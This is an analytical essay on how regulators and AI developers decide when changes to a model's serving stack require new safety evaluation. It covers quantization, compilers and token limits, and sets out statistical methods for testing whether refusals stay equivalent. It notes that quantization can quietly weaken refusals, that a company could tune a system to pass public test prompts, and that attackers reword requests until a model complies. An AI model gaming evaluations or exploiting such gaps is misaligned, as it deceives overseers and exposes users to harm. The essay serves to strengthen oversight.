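The Commission has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The law firm Freshfields says the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission assumes it does above this threshold. If a company can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

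Quantization uses far less compute than either threshold. Tan and colleagues quantized a model and repaired its refusals in less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Even at a generous 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the card would have performed at most 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, about 1/14,000 of the lower fallback threshold. A new kernel, a different temperature or a larger token budget uses no training compute.

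A host could therefore quantize a model with GPTQ, which badly weakened refusals in Kadadekar's tests, and stay far below the threshold. The Commission set the threshold high so that companies doing ordinary fine-tuning would not have to meet every obligation of a model developer. That is a reasonable aim, but the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how the modification affects safety.

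The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the original developer's further work on a model, including fine-tuning, is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new one. The developer's existing obligations continue, and for the most advanced models, the EU's Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

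### When the EU Code of Practice requires a new assessment

The Code is voluntary. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By the time it releases such a model, a developer that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

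The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer therefore has to write down in advance some of the changes that would invalidate its evaluation. For example, a company that tested an agent's hacking ability with up to 50 million tokens per task could list any higher token limit as one of these conditions.

Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change or event has "materially undermined" their explanation. The Code's examples include a material change in capabilities through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computation a model uses while answering). They also include new ways of building the model into products, serious incidents, and developments that make the original tests a worse guide to behaviour outside the laboratory. When a developer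 deliberately makes a change that triggers an update, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

A change to the serving stack alone can therefore require a new assessment under the Code. For example, raising an agent's token limit could require one even though the weights stay the same, which fits AISI's results on token budgets. An appendix to the Code also lists faster operation and running many copies in parallel as possible sources of systemic risk, so a speed improvement might matter too.

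Changes to number formats, kernels or chips aren't listed among the conditions for an update. A developer that makes one has to update its report only if it has reason to think that the model's capabilities or tendencies have materially changed, or that its earlier tests no longer apply. It may have no such reason until it tests the new system.

The Code partly deals with this by requiring less intensive tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. Each developer chooses when to run them and must justify its choice. It can base the schedule on time, training compute, user access, inference compute or the tools available to the model. A developer could add "new chip" or "new number format" as a trigger, but the Code doesn't require it. If the less intensive tests reveal a problem, the developer must investigate further or carry out a full assessment.

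Developers also have to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. A serving stack can change many times in six months, so this review would catch an overlooked effect rather late.

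Developers can also avoid some of the assessment work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been fully assessed. Under the Code, this comparison is between individual versions, so a developer might use it for a quantized copy of an evaluated model. The copy must not create a materially different risk scenario, and its scores for general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the original's, apart from negligible or minor increases. There must also be no known difference in tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

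Kadadekar's "hidden-danger" models show how this could go wrong, because a capability benchmark would not have revealed that they refused fewer harmful requests. The condition about known differences would exclude these models only if the developer had tested their refusals. The Code instructs developers to allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but a margin on capability scores would not protect against a drop in refusals, which those scores don't measure.

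Full assessments under the Code are also slow. The Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluation methods, so a developer that wants to raise a token limit may have to plan the change a month ahead. That is practical for a major product release, but developers that change kernels weekly have to rely mostly on the quicker tests.

### American state laws and companies' own frameworks

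California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so whether a new number format counts depends largely on each company's own criteria. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it largely into line with California's law, so similar questions are likely to arise there.

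*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that laws like SB 53 and the EU AI Act increasingly rely on evaluations without making clear which build of a model the developer tested. Ferrara wants every evaluation to state the precision and configuration. A label such as "4-bit" is not always enough, because the nominal precision understated the actual compression by a factor of three to 14 in the cases he examined.

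Ferrara also compared several open models at different levels of compression. The compressed models still refused harmful requests, unlike some of Kadadekar's, and chose unbiased answers on multiple-choice tests. But when he asked them open-ended questions, about a quarter of their answers contained stereotypes, in all eight languages he tried. This is good evidence that short tests can miss a problem that appears in longer answers, but weaker evidence that compression causes it. The rate stayed between about 24% and 27% across the compression levels he examined, and Ferrara acknowledges that the trend depends on which AI judge scores the answers. The two experiments used different models and compression methods, so a developer can't assume that its own system will behave like the models in either one.

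Early versions of developers' own safety frameworks tied new tests mainly to progress in training. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines the amount of training computation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. In October 2024, Anthropic set its triggers at a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

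Moving a finished model to a new chip or a coarser number format would not have set off either compute trigger. Anthropic's six-month trigger could have covered better tools and prompts, but only as they accumulated. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, if they meant that an earlier report no longer reasonably applied. OpenAI's examples were allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. A large increase in an agent's working time could plausibly have counted as a new feature. Replacing a kernel probably would not have counted, unless someone had already found that it changed the model's behaviour.

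### What outsiders can find out

Under nearly all these rules, the developer decides whether its own change is important enough to report. To check that decision, an outsider needs a chain of custody, a checkable link from a published evaluation to the exact system now being served. Abraham and Bucknall looked for one at nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and also examined seven hosts.

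One researcher answered a fixed set of questions about each company using its public documents and ordinary access to its API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The audit covers only what the companies make public, so a company that scored zero may still have internal records.

| What the developer provides | Number of developers, out of nine |
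|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| New safety evaluations for major releases | 6 |
| A documented way to select a fixed version | 5 |
| Terms that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the fixed version behind each general name | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed version available through the API | 1 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 |
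| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most of these developers publish a good deal about safety, and six repeat their evaluations for major releases. But outsiders can't establish whether the results describe the system that answers their requests. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can select a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results.

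Anthropic is the only developer that names a fixed version, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it tested the final released version. But some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, though it means that not every figure describes the released version. Customers still cannot confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the named version are the ones Anthropic tested.

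General names are even less reliable. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the seven developers with both an API and a consumer chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses, so a regulator can't safely apply test results from the chatbot to the API, or the other way round.

The same model can also differ from one host to another. By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI, the one host that publishes its number formats, serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the format. Together AI's example suggests that the other hosts could publish this information too.

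*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reached a similar result for seven developers and six hosts. It checked whether public documents named the evaluated version, named the served version, and explained when a change in behaviour would lead to new tests. No company did all of this. The two audits share several key terms and rely on the same kind of public evidence, and it is unclear whether separate teams carried them out, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

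### Content hashes

A content hash is a short code calculated from a file. If one bit of the file changes, the code almost certainly changes too. Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's audit, identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash during a test can later check whether the host is offering the same files.

If the developer hashes only the weights, a new system prompt, filter or kernel won't change the hash. *The name is not the model* describes a small experiment with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts. Two routes under the same model name refused differently. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the recorded system prompt, while refusals on the other route never did. An outsider couldn't tell whether the model had invented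 the rule or a hidden part of the service had added it. This is a single case, but a hash of the weights would not have explained the difference.

A hash of the complete configuration record would cover more, but outsiders can't calculate it independently for a closed model, so they have to trust that the published hash belongs to the running system. Some processors could reduce the need for that trust because they can sign a statement of exactly which software they have loaded, a process called attestation. The Safety & Security Chapter recommends attested hardware to prevent the theft of weights. The same signature could in principle let an evaluator check a served configuration without seeing the weights, if the developer extended attestation to every layer that matters.

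### Comparing systems from the outside

An outsider can also send the same prompts to two services, or to one service at different times, and compare the answers. This doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but detecting small differences takes many requests. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the probability of the word "know" differed by about three percentage points between two configurations. A tester who saw only the randomly sampled word would need about 4,000 answers from each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the service returned the probabilities, a few requests might be enough. Monitoring tools can combine evidence from many prompts, so each prompt needs fewer requests.

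*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* compared several services that offered DeepSeek V3, tested one system in different languages, and repeated fixed prompts over 30 days. Behaviour varied with the service, the language and the date, but nobody outside the companies could trace the variation to a particular change. A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two systems are the same either, because the tester may have chosen prompts that don't reveal the difference.

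*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers who rely on a hosted model publish a small set of test prompts with their papers. The prompts would check behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusing a certain request or calling a tool in the correct format. A developer could attach a similar set to a system card for customers to run at any time. But if all the prompts were public, a company could tune its system to pass them while other behaviour changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving some of them only to qualified outsiders.

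Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone with suitable hardware can run the original weights and use the results as a reference. Their developers can also supply tests. In 2025 Moonshot released a set that compares other hosts' versions of Kimi K2 with its own service, mainly on how accurately the model calls tools. Passing shows that a host can run the model properly for tool calling, but it is little evidence about refusals. Testing refusals would need separate prompts, and Ferrara's findings suggest that some of them should call for long answers in several languages.

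### Access for outside evaluators

Outside tests also need legal permission. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's audit restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad clauses against using a service to build a competing product. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and news reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. Developers understandably want to stop rivals from copying their models, but the same wording can discourage a university or safety institute from checking whether a published result still holds. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by evaluators who disclose their methods and notify the company.

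The EU Code already requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A developer is exempt if its model counts as similarly safe or safer. A developer could wrongly claim this exemption for a quantized copy with weaker refusals, and so avoid the outside testing that would have exposed the mistake.

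Access through an API lets evaluators repeat a test, but it doesn't show them the configuration. Signatories also have to keep a detailed description of how the model fits into their AI systems and how the software components feed into one another. They must keep it for at least ten years after release and give it to the AI Office on request. If a developer included versions of its kernels, number formats and routing rules in that description, the AI Office could compare the evaluated system with the served one without making either configuration public.

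## Tool qualification and change-control plans compared on one upgrade

Suppose a developer serves a frontier model on two kinds of chip, A and B, and builds the kernels for both with the same compiler. The compiler's supplier releases a new version that makes the service 6% faster, and the developer wants to install it everywhere within two weeks. The weights, number format, system prompt and filters will stay the same. The developer ran its last full safety evaluation, the baseline, on kernels built with the old version.

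### The upgrade under tool qualification

The developer first asks whether anyone verifies the compiler's output. A faulty compiler could put an error into the service, so the compiler needs qualification unless other checks would expose the error. The developer's engineers check each kernel's results against a slow, precise calculation, and the safety evaluation runs the compiled model on thousands of prompts. Like most aircraft companies, the developer relies on tests instead of qualifying the compiler.

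Those tests are evidence only about the program the old compiler produced. The engineers rebuild that program from the configuration record, compare its kernels with the new ones, and find that 90 of the 400 differ. Every answer is computed using some of those 90, so every result obtained by running the model depends on the old compiler. These results include the refusal tests, the capability tests, the outside testers' attacks and the tests of any probe that reads the model's activations.

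Little of the evidence still applies after the upgrade, apart from reviews of the source code. Another exception might be test results for an output filter that reads only finished text and runs on separate servers with the old compiler. Those results still apply if the developer tested the filter on a stored set of answers.

If the automatic grader is a language model running on the same chips, the upgrade changes the grader too, which is easy to overlook. The FAA calls for an impact analysis when a qualified tool's operating environment changes. Here, the developer could compare the labels that the old and new builds of the grader give to the same stored answers.

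Read literally, the aviation rule requires the developer to repeat every test that ran on the old kernels, including the exercises with expert panels. The developer might hope to avoid some of this by qualifying the compiler after all. As a partial precedent, the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that a company can meet some of its test objectives by qualifying an automatic code generator and verifying a representative set of input files, though the forum distinguishes this from qualifying a compiler.

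Qualification would be less useful for a language model, because even a compiler with no bugs can change the model's answers through rounding. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, found most of its examples of such differences while preparing to serve Kimi K2.5, then saw the same problem with Qwen3.5-MoE. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. They also combine results from several chips twice in every layer, so rounding can differ in many places. Qualification could show that the compiler translates formulas correctly, but the developer would still not know whether the model refuses the same requests.

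### The upgrade under a change-control plan

Now suppose a regulator approved a change-control plan at the model's initial release. The developer first checks whether the plan describes this upgrade. The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that a manufacturer can test, so an entry should cover, for example, new versions of a named compiler on chips A and B, as long as every operation keeps its present number format. "Infrastructure updates" would be too vague. The number-format condition is needed because a compiler can change precision by itself, as Google's XLA did when it converted some of Claude's operations to FP32. The plan would not cover an upgrade that did this.

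The plan also requires the developer to send 4,000 secret harmful prompts to the old and new builds on each kind of chip, using greedy sampling and the batch sizes found in production. The share of safe answers may fall by no more than 0.5 percentage points, and the flip rate must stay below 1%. Vitale suggests this 1% limit for safety prompts and a limit of 3% to 5% for mathematics and chat. The developer must also repeat its automated hacking tests and check the probe.

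On chip A, 24 answers become unsafe and 12 become safe. The flip rate is 0.9% and the net loss is 0.3 points, so the upgrade passes if the developer ignores sampling error. On chip B, 50 answers become unsafe and 46 become safe. The net loss is only 0.1 points, but the flip rate is 2.4%, so the upgrade fails.

The developer records the failure, keeps the old compiler on chip B and looks for the cause. If the test servers had the wrong system prompt, the upgrade didn't cause the failure and the developer may test again. If a new attention kernel caused the flips, repeating the test until it passes would violate the plan. The developer can instead keep the old compiler, ask for a separate review, or wait for a corrected version and test that.

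The FDA's 2017 guidance lets manufacturers release a change that needs no new submission while another change awaits review, if they can install it independently. By similar reasoning, the developer can upgrade chip A alone, but its configuration record must then list two compiler versions. The developer also needs separate results for each kind of chip. Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards" for its three chip platforms, and InfoQ concludes that any infrastructure change therefore needs validation on all of them.

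The FDA also recommends that public documents summarise a device's planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and arrangements for informing users. AI developers could publish the same information.

### The two regimes side by side

| | Aviation's tool and retesting rules | Change-control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What gets approval | The product as built with one compiler version; a tool needs qualification only if nobody checks its output | The product, together with a process for changing it |
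| What triggers review | A possible effect; different compiled code is enough | A possible effect brings the change under the plan; a measured effect beyond the limits stops it |
| Baseline | The compiled program that the company tested | The original product and the latest version |
| Who decides | The company analyses the change; the regulator examines major ones | The regulator approves the limits; the company applies them |
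| Evidence | Repeated tests of the compiled program, or evidence about the tool | The tests promised in the plan, with fixed pass marks |
| Speed | Slow whenever the compiled code changes widely | Slow to set up, then as fast as the promised tests |
| Typical failure | The company keeps an old compiler to avoid retesting | A change passes but causes a harm that the plan didn't test for |

In the top-k fault of 2025, Anthropic exposed the compiler bug by rewriting its sampling code, not by upgrading the compiler. Aviation's rule would have required new tests because the rewritten code produced a different compiled program. A change-control plan that listed only compiler upgrades would not have covered the rewrite, so Anthropic would have had to judge its importance separately, when its engineers believed they were removing a fault. Aviation has the better trigger in this case, but the new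 tests would have found the bug only if they included the batch sizes at which it appeared.

### No complete specification

Aircraft engineers can retest a new build against written requirements, but a language model has no complete specification to test against. This gap is a greater problem for the aviation approach than for change-control plans, because the aviation approach relies on such tests to catch errors introduced by an unqualified compiler.

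Its defenders can reply that engineers can still check each kernel's arithmetic. Researchers are also building better compiler tests. Shen (2026), in *Data-driven Test Generation for Fuzzing AI Compiler*, reuses tests written for AI libraries to check how a compiler loads a model, and generates varied networks of operations to check how it optimizes them. Tests like these can find wrong calculations, but they can't show whether a correct calculation with different rounding will change whether the model refuses a request.

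A change-control plan partly avoids the problem by comparing the new system with the old one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure changes in the tendencies that safety training gives a model. It adapts three checks used on laboratory scales: whether the method gives the same reading twice, whether it reads known standards correctly, and how small a difference it can detect. Most of the noise came from the model's variability rather than the AI judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

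The method is meant for updates that change a model's weights, but its designers adapted it from a way to measure whether faster serving harms quality. A developer could therefore reasonably try it on a compiler upgrade. The developer could first compare the old build with itself, which should show no drift, and then with a deliberately weakened build, which should show some.

If the baseline gives dangerous answers to some requests, a new build that gives the same answers will pass the comparison. A change-control plan for a medical device also has to keep the device within its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no use that narrow. Defenders of such a plan for a model can reply that it needs to preserve only the properties on which the developer based its decision to deploy.

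### Inputs that nobody has tested

Engineers can't test every input to an aircraft program either, but they can often divide the inputs into ranges that the program handles the same way, then test each range and its limits. A harmful request can take countless forms, and nobody knows in advance which ones a model will handle the same way.

This problem affects the change-control plan more because the plan relies on a finite set of promised tests. The best argument for tool qualification is that evidence about a compiler also applies to prompts nobody has tried. If the compiler had to preserve the order and precision of every addition, and the other software stayed the same, both builds should give identical results on the same chip for any prompt. But that requirement would rule out many of the optimizations that make an upgrade worth installing. Ordinary qualification provides a much weaker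 guarantee because it allows harmless-looking changes in rounding.

Defenders of the plan can reply that, besides running tests, a developer can install the upgrade on a few servers first and monitor the answers. After the 2025 fault that put Thai and Chinese characters into English replies, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test would catch the same symptom but not a missing refusal, so monitoring has to cover safety failures too.

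### Frequent changes

Serving stacks change far more often than flight control computers, and a developer may make several more changes before a full evaluation of the first one ends.

Frequent change hurts the aviation approach most. One reply is that AI is making compilers cheaper to check. In *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, Lebar (2026) describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that searched compiler code. They found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, including many that would make it produce incorrect programs. Tools released the day after the article appeared seemed to cut the cost per serious bug found to about a fifth, though Lebar stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

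These searches could make examining every new compiler version affordable. But they weaken the case for qualification, because a company would struggle to declare a compiler trustworthy while agents kept finding faults in it, and each repair would create another version to assess. A developer would gain more by checking whether the known bugs affect its own kernels. Aviation's supporting guidance also discusses published lists of compiler errors, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software.

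A change-control plan copes better with frequent updates, but they still strain it. The FDA expects manufacturers to consider how planned changes affect each other, and *n* kinds of change form

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs. Ten kinds of change therefore form 45 pairs, before anyone considers three at once. A developer can reduce this work by combining a week's changes into one release and testing the whole release against the baseline. If it fails, however, the developer has to find out which change was responsible.

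Vitale estimates that a developer could also cut testing by 80% by measuring three configurations and predicting another 12. This does not extend to new serving programs, whose effects he attributes to choices such as how they fuse kernels. Compilers involve similar choices, so a developer should probably measure the effects of each upgrade, at least until someone shows that they are predictable.

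### Users who search for weak points

An aircraft meets dangerous weather by chance, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies, then share the wording that worked. This weakens any plan whose limits apply to averages, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. In the example, Chip A passed its test even though the new build gave unsafe answers to 24 prompts that the old build had handled safely.

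Publishing the plan could also help attackers find what it leaves out. The plan's defenders can reply that the developer could publish its methods and limits, keep the prompts secret, and add tests that imitate attackers. Before the upgrade, the developer could save attacks that nearly succeeded, then run them again on the new build. It could also give outside testers a few hours to look for weaknesses the upgrade created, which the saved attacks would not test for.

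Attackers are also a problem for tool qualification, because a compiler's long record of successful use is weaker evidence if ordinary users never trigger the faults an attacker would seek. Defenders of qualification can fairly reply that it was meant to control mistakes in development, and that other safeguards should stop attacks. But then a qualified compiler would add little to the case that the model resists misuse.

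### Which elements transfer

Tool qualification and change-control plans both tie evidence to a configuration. An AI developer can do the same by publishing a refusal rate together with the compiler version, chip and other configuration details used to measure it.

Aviation's impact analysis is most useful for tracing how a change to one component affects the others. A developer can use it to show that a text filter on separate servers needs no new test, or that an upgraded grader does. It is less useful inside the model, where nearly every answer depends on the same kernels, so the developer has to measure the upgrade's effect there.

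Limits approved in advance suit frequent updates better than a fresh decision each time. They need to cover flips, dangerous capabilities and attacks as well as average refusal rates. Comparison with the original is also useful here, because it stops small losses from adding up unnoticed. In the example, the old build was the baseline, so one comparison was enough. At the next upgrade, the developer will need to compare the new build with both the baseline and the version it replaces. The developer therefore has to keep the original build in working order or at least store its answers, though stored answers won't cover prompts added later.

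Aviation requires every affected test to be repeated when the compiled code differs. A model developer can't follow that rule in full, because it can't convene expert panels after every compiler upgrade. It needs measured evidence that the earlier panel results still apply. Formally qualifying every tool would cost too much because the tools change so often, and qualifying a compiler wouldn't show whether those results still apply. An automatic grader should be qualified, however, if the developer accepts its labels without checking them. People should label a sample of answers to measure the grader's error rate, and repeat the check whenever the grader or its serving stack changes.

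## How to test whether a changed system is still equivalent

In the compiler example, the upgrade passed on chip A only because the developer ignored sampling error. The net loss was 0.3 percentage points, against a limit of 0.5, but another 4,000 prompts of the same kind might have given a loss of 0.1 points or 0.6. The developer needs a rule for deciding when to rely on a result like this.

### The paired design

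The developer sends the same prompts to the baseline and the new configuration and compares the results prompt by prompt. If *N* is the number of prompts, *b* the number of answers that go from safe to unsafe, and *c* the number that go from unsafe to safe, then

flip rate = (b + c) / N

net change = (b − c) / N

A positive net change therefore means that more answers became unsafe than became safe.

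Pairing results by prompt makes the comparison more precise because prompts on which both systems agree add almost no noise. In a typical case described in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a model gets half the questions right and 10% of results flip between runs. Treating the two runs as independent would then overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

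The developer should also run the baseline a second time, to see how many results flip when nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions, using greedy sampling:

| Change | Flip rate | Net loss of accuracy (points) | Evidence of a real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command run again) | 1.31% | −0.02 | None |
| A100 chips instead of H100 | 2.73% | −0.14 | None |
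| FP8 version of the model | 8.71% | −0.04 | None |
| FP8 attention and attention cache | 9.03% | 0.79 | Strong |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | 1.73 | Strong |

The two FP8 changes flipped almost the same share of results, but only one made the model less accurate. Kübler and colleagues conclude that developers should judge degradation by whether more results flip from correct to incorrect than the reverse, rather than by the total number of flips. That is right for an average score. For refusals, as in Vitale's migration, the flip rate matters too, but the developer has to compare it with the flip rate between repeated runs of the unchanged system. If that rate is already 1.3%, an upgrade is unlikely to meet the 1% limit that Vitale suggests for safety prompts.

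The repeat run should also use different servers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between server instances.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) also ran a form of speculative decoding that in theory leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, so any measured loss of quality would point to a software bug. This check exposed two bugs that he would otherwise have recorded as quality losses.

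### What the blocked migration can support

In Vitale's migration, where 65 of 520 answers became unsafe and 59 became safe, the net change was 1.15 points. Its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N = √(124 − 36/520) / 520 ≈ 2.14 points

The 95% interval is the net change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It runs from a 3.0-point fall in unsafe answers to a 5.3-point rise.

The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the new system was less safe overall. If flips were equally likely in both directions, 65 or more of the 124 would go towards unsafe about a third of the time. But the interval also includes a five-point rise, which would be a serious loss, so the test doesn't show that the systems were equivalent either. Reporting "no significant difference" would be true but misleading, because a small enough test hardly ever finds one. With 52 prompts and the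 same proportions, the interval would have included even a 14-point rise.

The 520 prompts give a much clearer estimate of the flip rate, 23.85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 28% before allowing for scorer error.

These intervals apply to harmful requests in general, with the 520 prompts as a sample. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A developer that cares only about these 520 prompts, and can reproduce the answers exactly, has no sampling error to account for.

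Companies and researchers often claim equivalence without the evidence for it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None had a numerical margin set in advance or came with the question-by-question results a reader would need to check the claim.

### Setting a margin in advance

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer assumes that the new system is worse by at least a chosen margin, and passes it only if the data rule this out. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a system whose true loss equals the margin, the new system passes when

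net change + 1.645 × SE < margin

For Vitale's migration, the left side is 4.7 points, so the new system would pass with a margin of five points but fail with a margin of one. On chip A, where 36 of 4,000 answers flipped, the left side is 0.55 points, so the upgrade narrowly exceeds its limit of 0.5. The formula is only approximate with so few flips, and the developer should use a score interval, which is more reliable for small counts.

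Missing the limit doesn't prove that the upgrade did harm. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) calls a paired test's result equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin, different if it lies entirely outside, and otherwise inconclusive. Chip A's result is inconclusive, and so is Vitale's with a one-point margin. After an inconclusive safety test, the developer should keep the baseline in service, as it would after a failure, but it can reasonably plan a larger test.

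For drug trials, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wants companies to justify their choice of margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no rule covers every situation. It uses a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a drug whose true difference from the comparator equals the margin. EMA's draft replacement for this guidance, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comment until May 2026.

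An AI developer should base the equivalence margin on the harm a lost refusal could cause. A one-point drop in the refusal rate might be tolerable for requests to write insults but not for requests about biological weapons. Margins from other fields can be far too wide. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on Korean and English puzzles, sets a margin of 10 points, so it counts statistically detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points as equivalent. A 10-point margin may suit puzzles, but it would let a refusal rate fall from 99% to almost 89%.

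The developer must also choose the margin before seeing the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) discloses that its three-point margin was set afterwards. A developer that did this with a safety test could pick a margin wide enough for the upgrade to pass.

### How many prompts a test needs

The number of prompts depends on the flip rate and the margin:

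n ≈ (z<sub>a</sub> + z<sub>b</sub>)² × flip rate / margin²

Here z<sub>a</sub> is 1.645 for a 5% one-sided error, and z<sub>b</sub> is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a system with no true net change will pass. With Vitale's flip rate and a one-point margin,

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.2385 / 0.01² ≈ 14,750

This is about 28 times as many prompts as he used. The table gives rounded figures for other cases.

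| Flip rate | 2-point margin | 1-point margin | 0.5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 450 | 1,850 | 7,400 |
| 8% | 1,250 | 4,950 | 19,800 |
| 23.85% | 3,700 | 14,750 | 59,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. That number also depends on the flip rate, much more than on the difficulty of the questions. Singh finds that certifying a compressed model within two points takes about 2,164 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but only 749 from the harder GPQA, because compressed models typically flip 14% of MMLU results and 4.8% of GPQA results. A developer therefore needs a small pilot run to estimate the flip rate before planning the main test.

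This formula fits a one-sided test, although Singh presents it for a two-sided test, which asks whether the new system is neither much worse nor much better. A two-sided test needs about 39% more prompts for the same power, because the result has to fall within a limit on each side.

The formula can also underestimate the number of prompts needed, because it assumes that the upgrade has no true effect on the average. On that assumption, chip A needed about 2,200 prompts, and the developer used 4,000. But if the true loss is 0.3 points, it is only 0.2 points from the limit, and the developer would need about 13,900 prompts.

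### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so serious that the developer hopes to see none at all. If none occur in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even at 0.1%, a service that received a million requests like those tested would give 1,000 harmful answers.

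### When the scorer is wrong

An AI judge makes two kinds of mistake. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, measure both on a small set of answers that people have labelled, then correct the pass threshold for a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. Suppose the judge flags a share *TPR* of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *FPR* of the safe ones. Then

measured unsafe rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true unsafe rate

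If the judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 2% of safe ones, a true unsafe-answer rate of 5% will appear as 6.4%. Feng and colleagues also make the threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which are estimated from a small sample.

If the judge makes the same mistakes on both systems, its false positive rate cancels out when they are compared. A true loss of one point then appears as 0.88 points, so the developer should multiply the margin by 0.88. The false positive rate doesn't cancel out if the new system writes differently enough to change it. Kadadekar found that quantized models sometimes word their refusals in longer and more varied ways. If this raised the judge's false positive rate from 2% to 3%, the developer would see a loss of almost one point where none had occurred.

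A judge can also give the same reply different labels. The judge in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* labelled 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The other 1.5% would count as flips even though no text had changed, which is enough to exceed a 1% limit. Scoring identical answers only once prevents these false flips.

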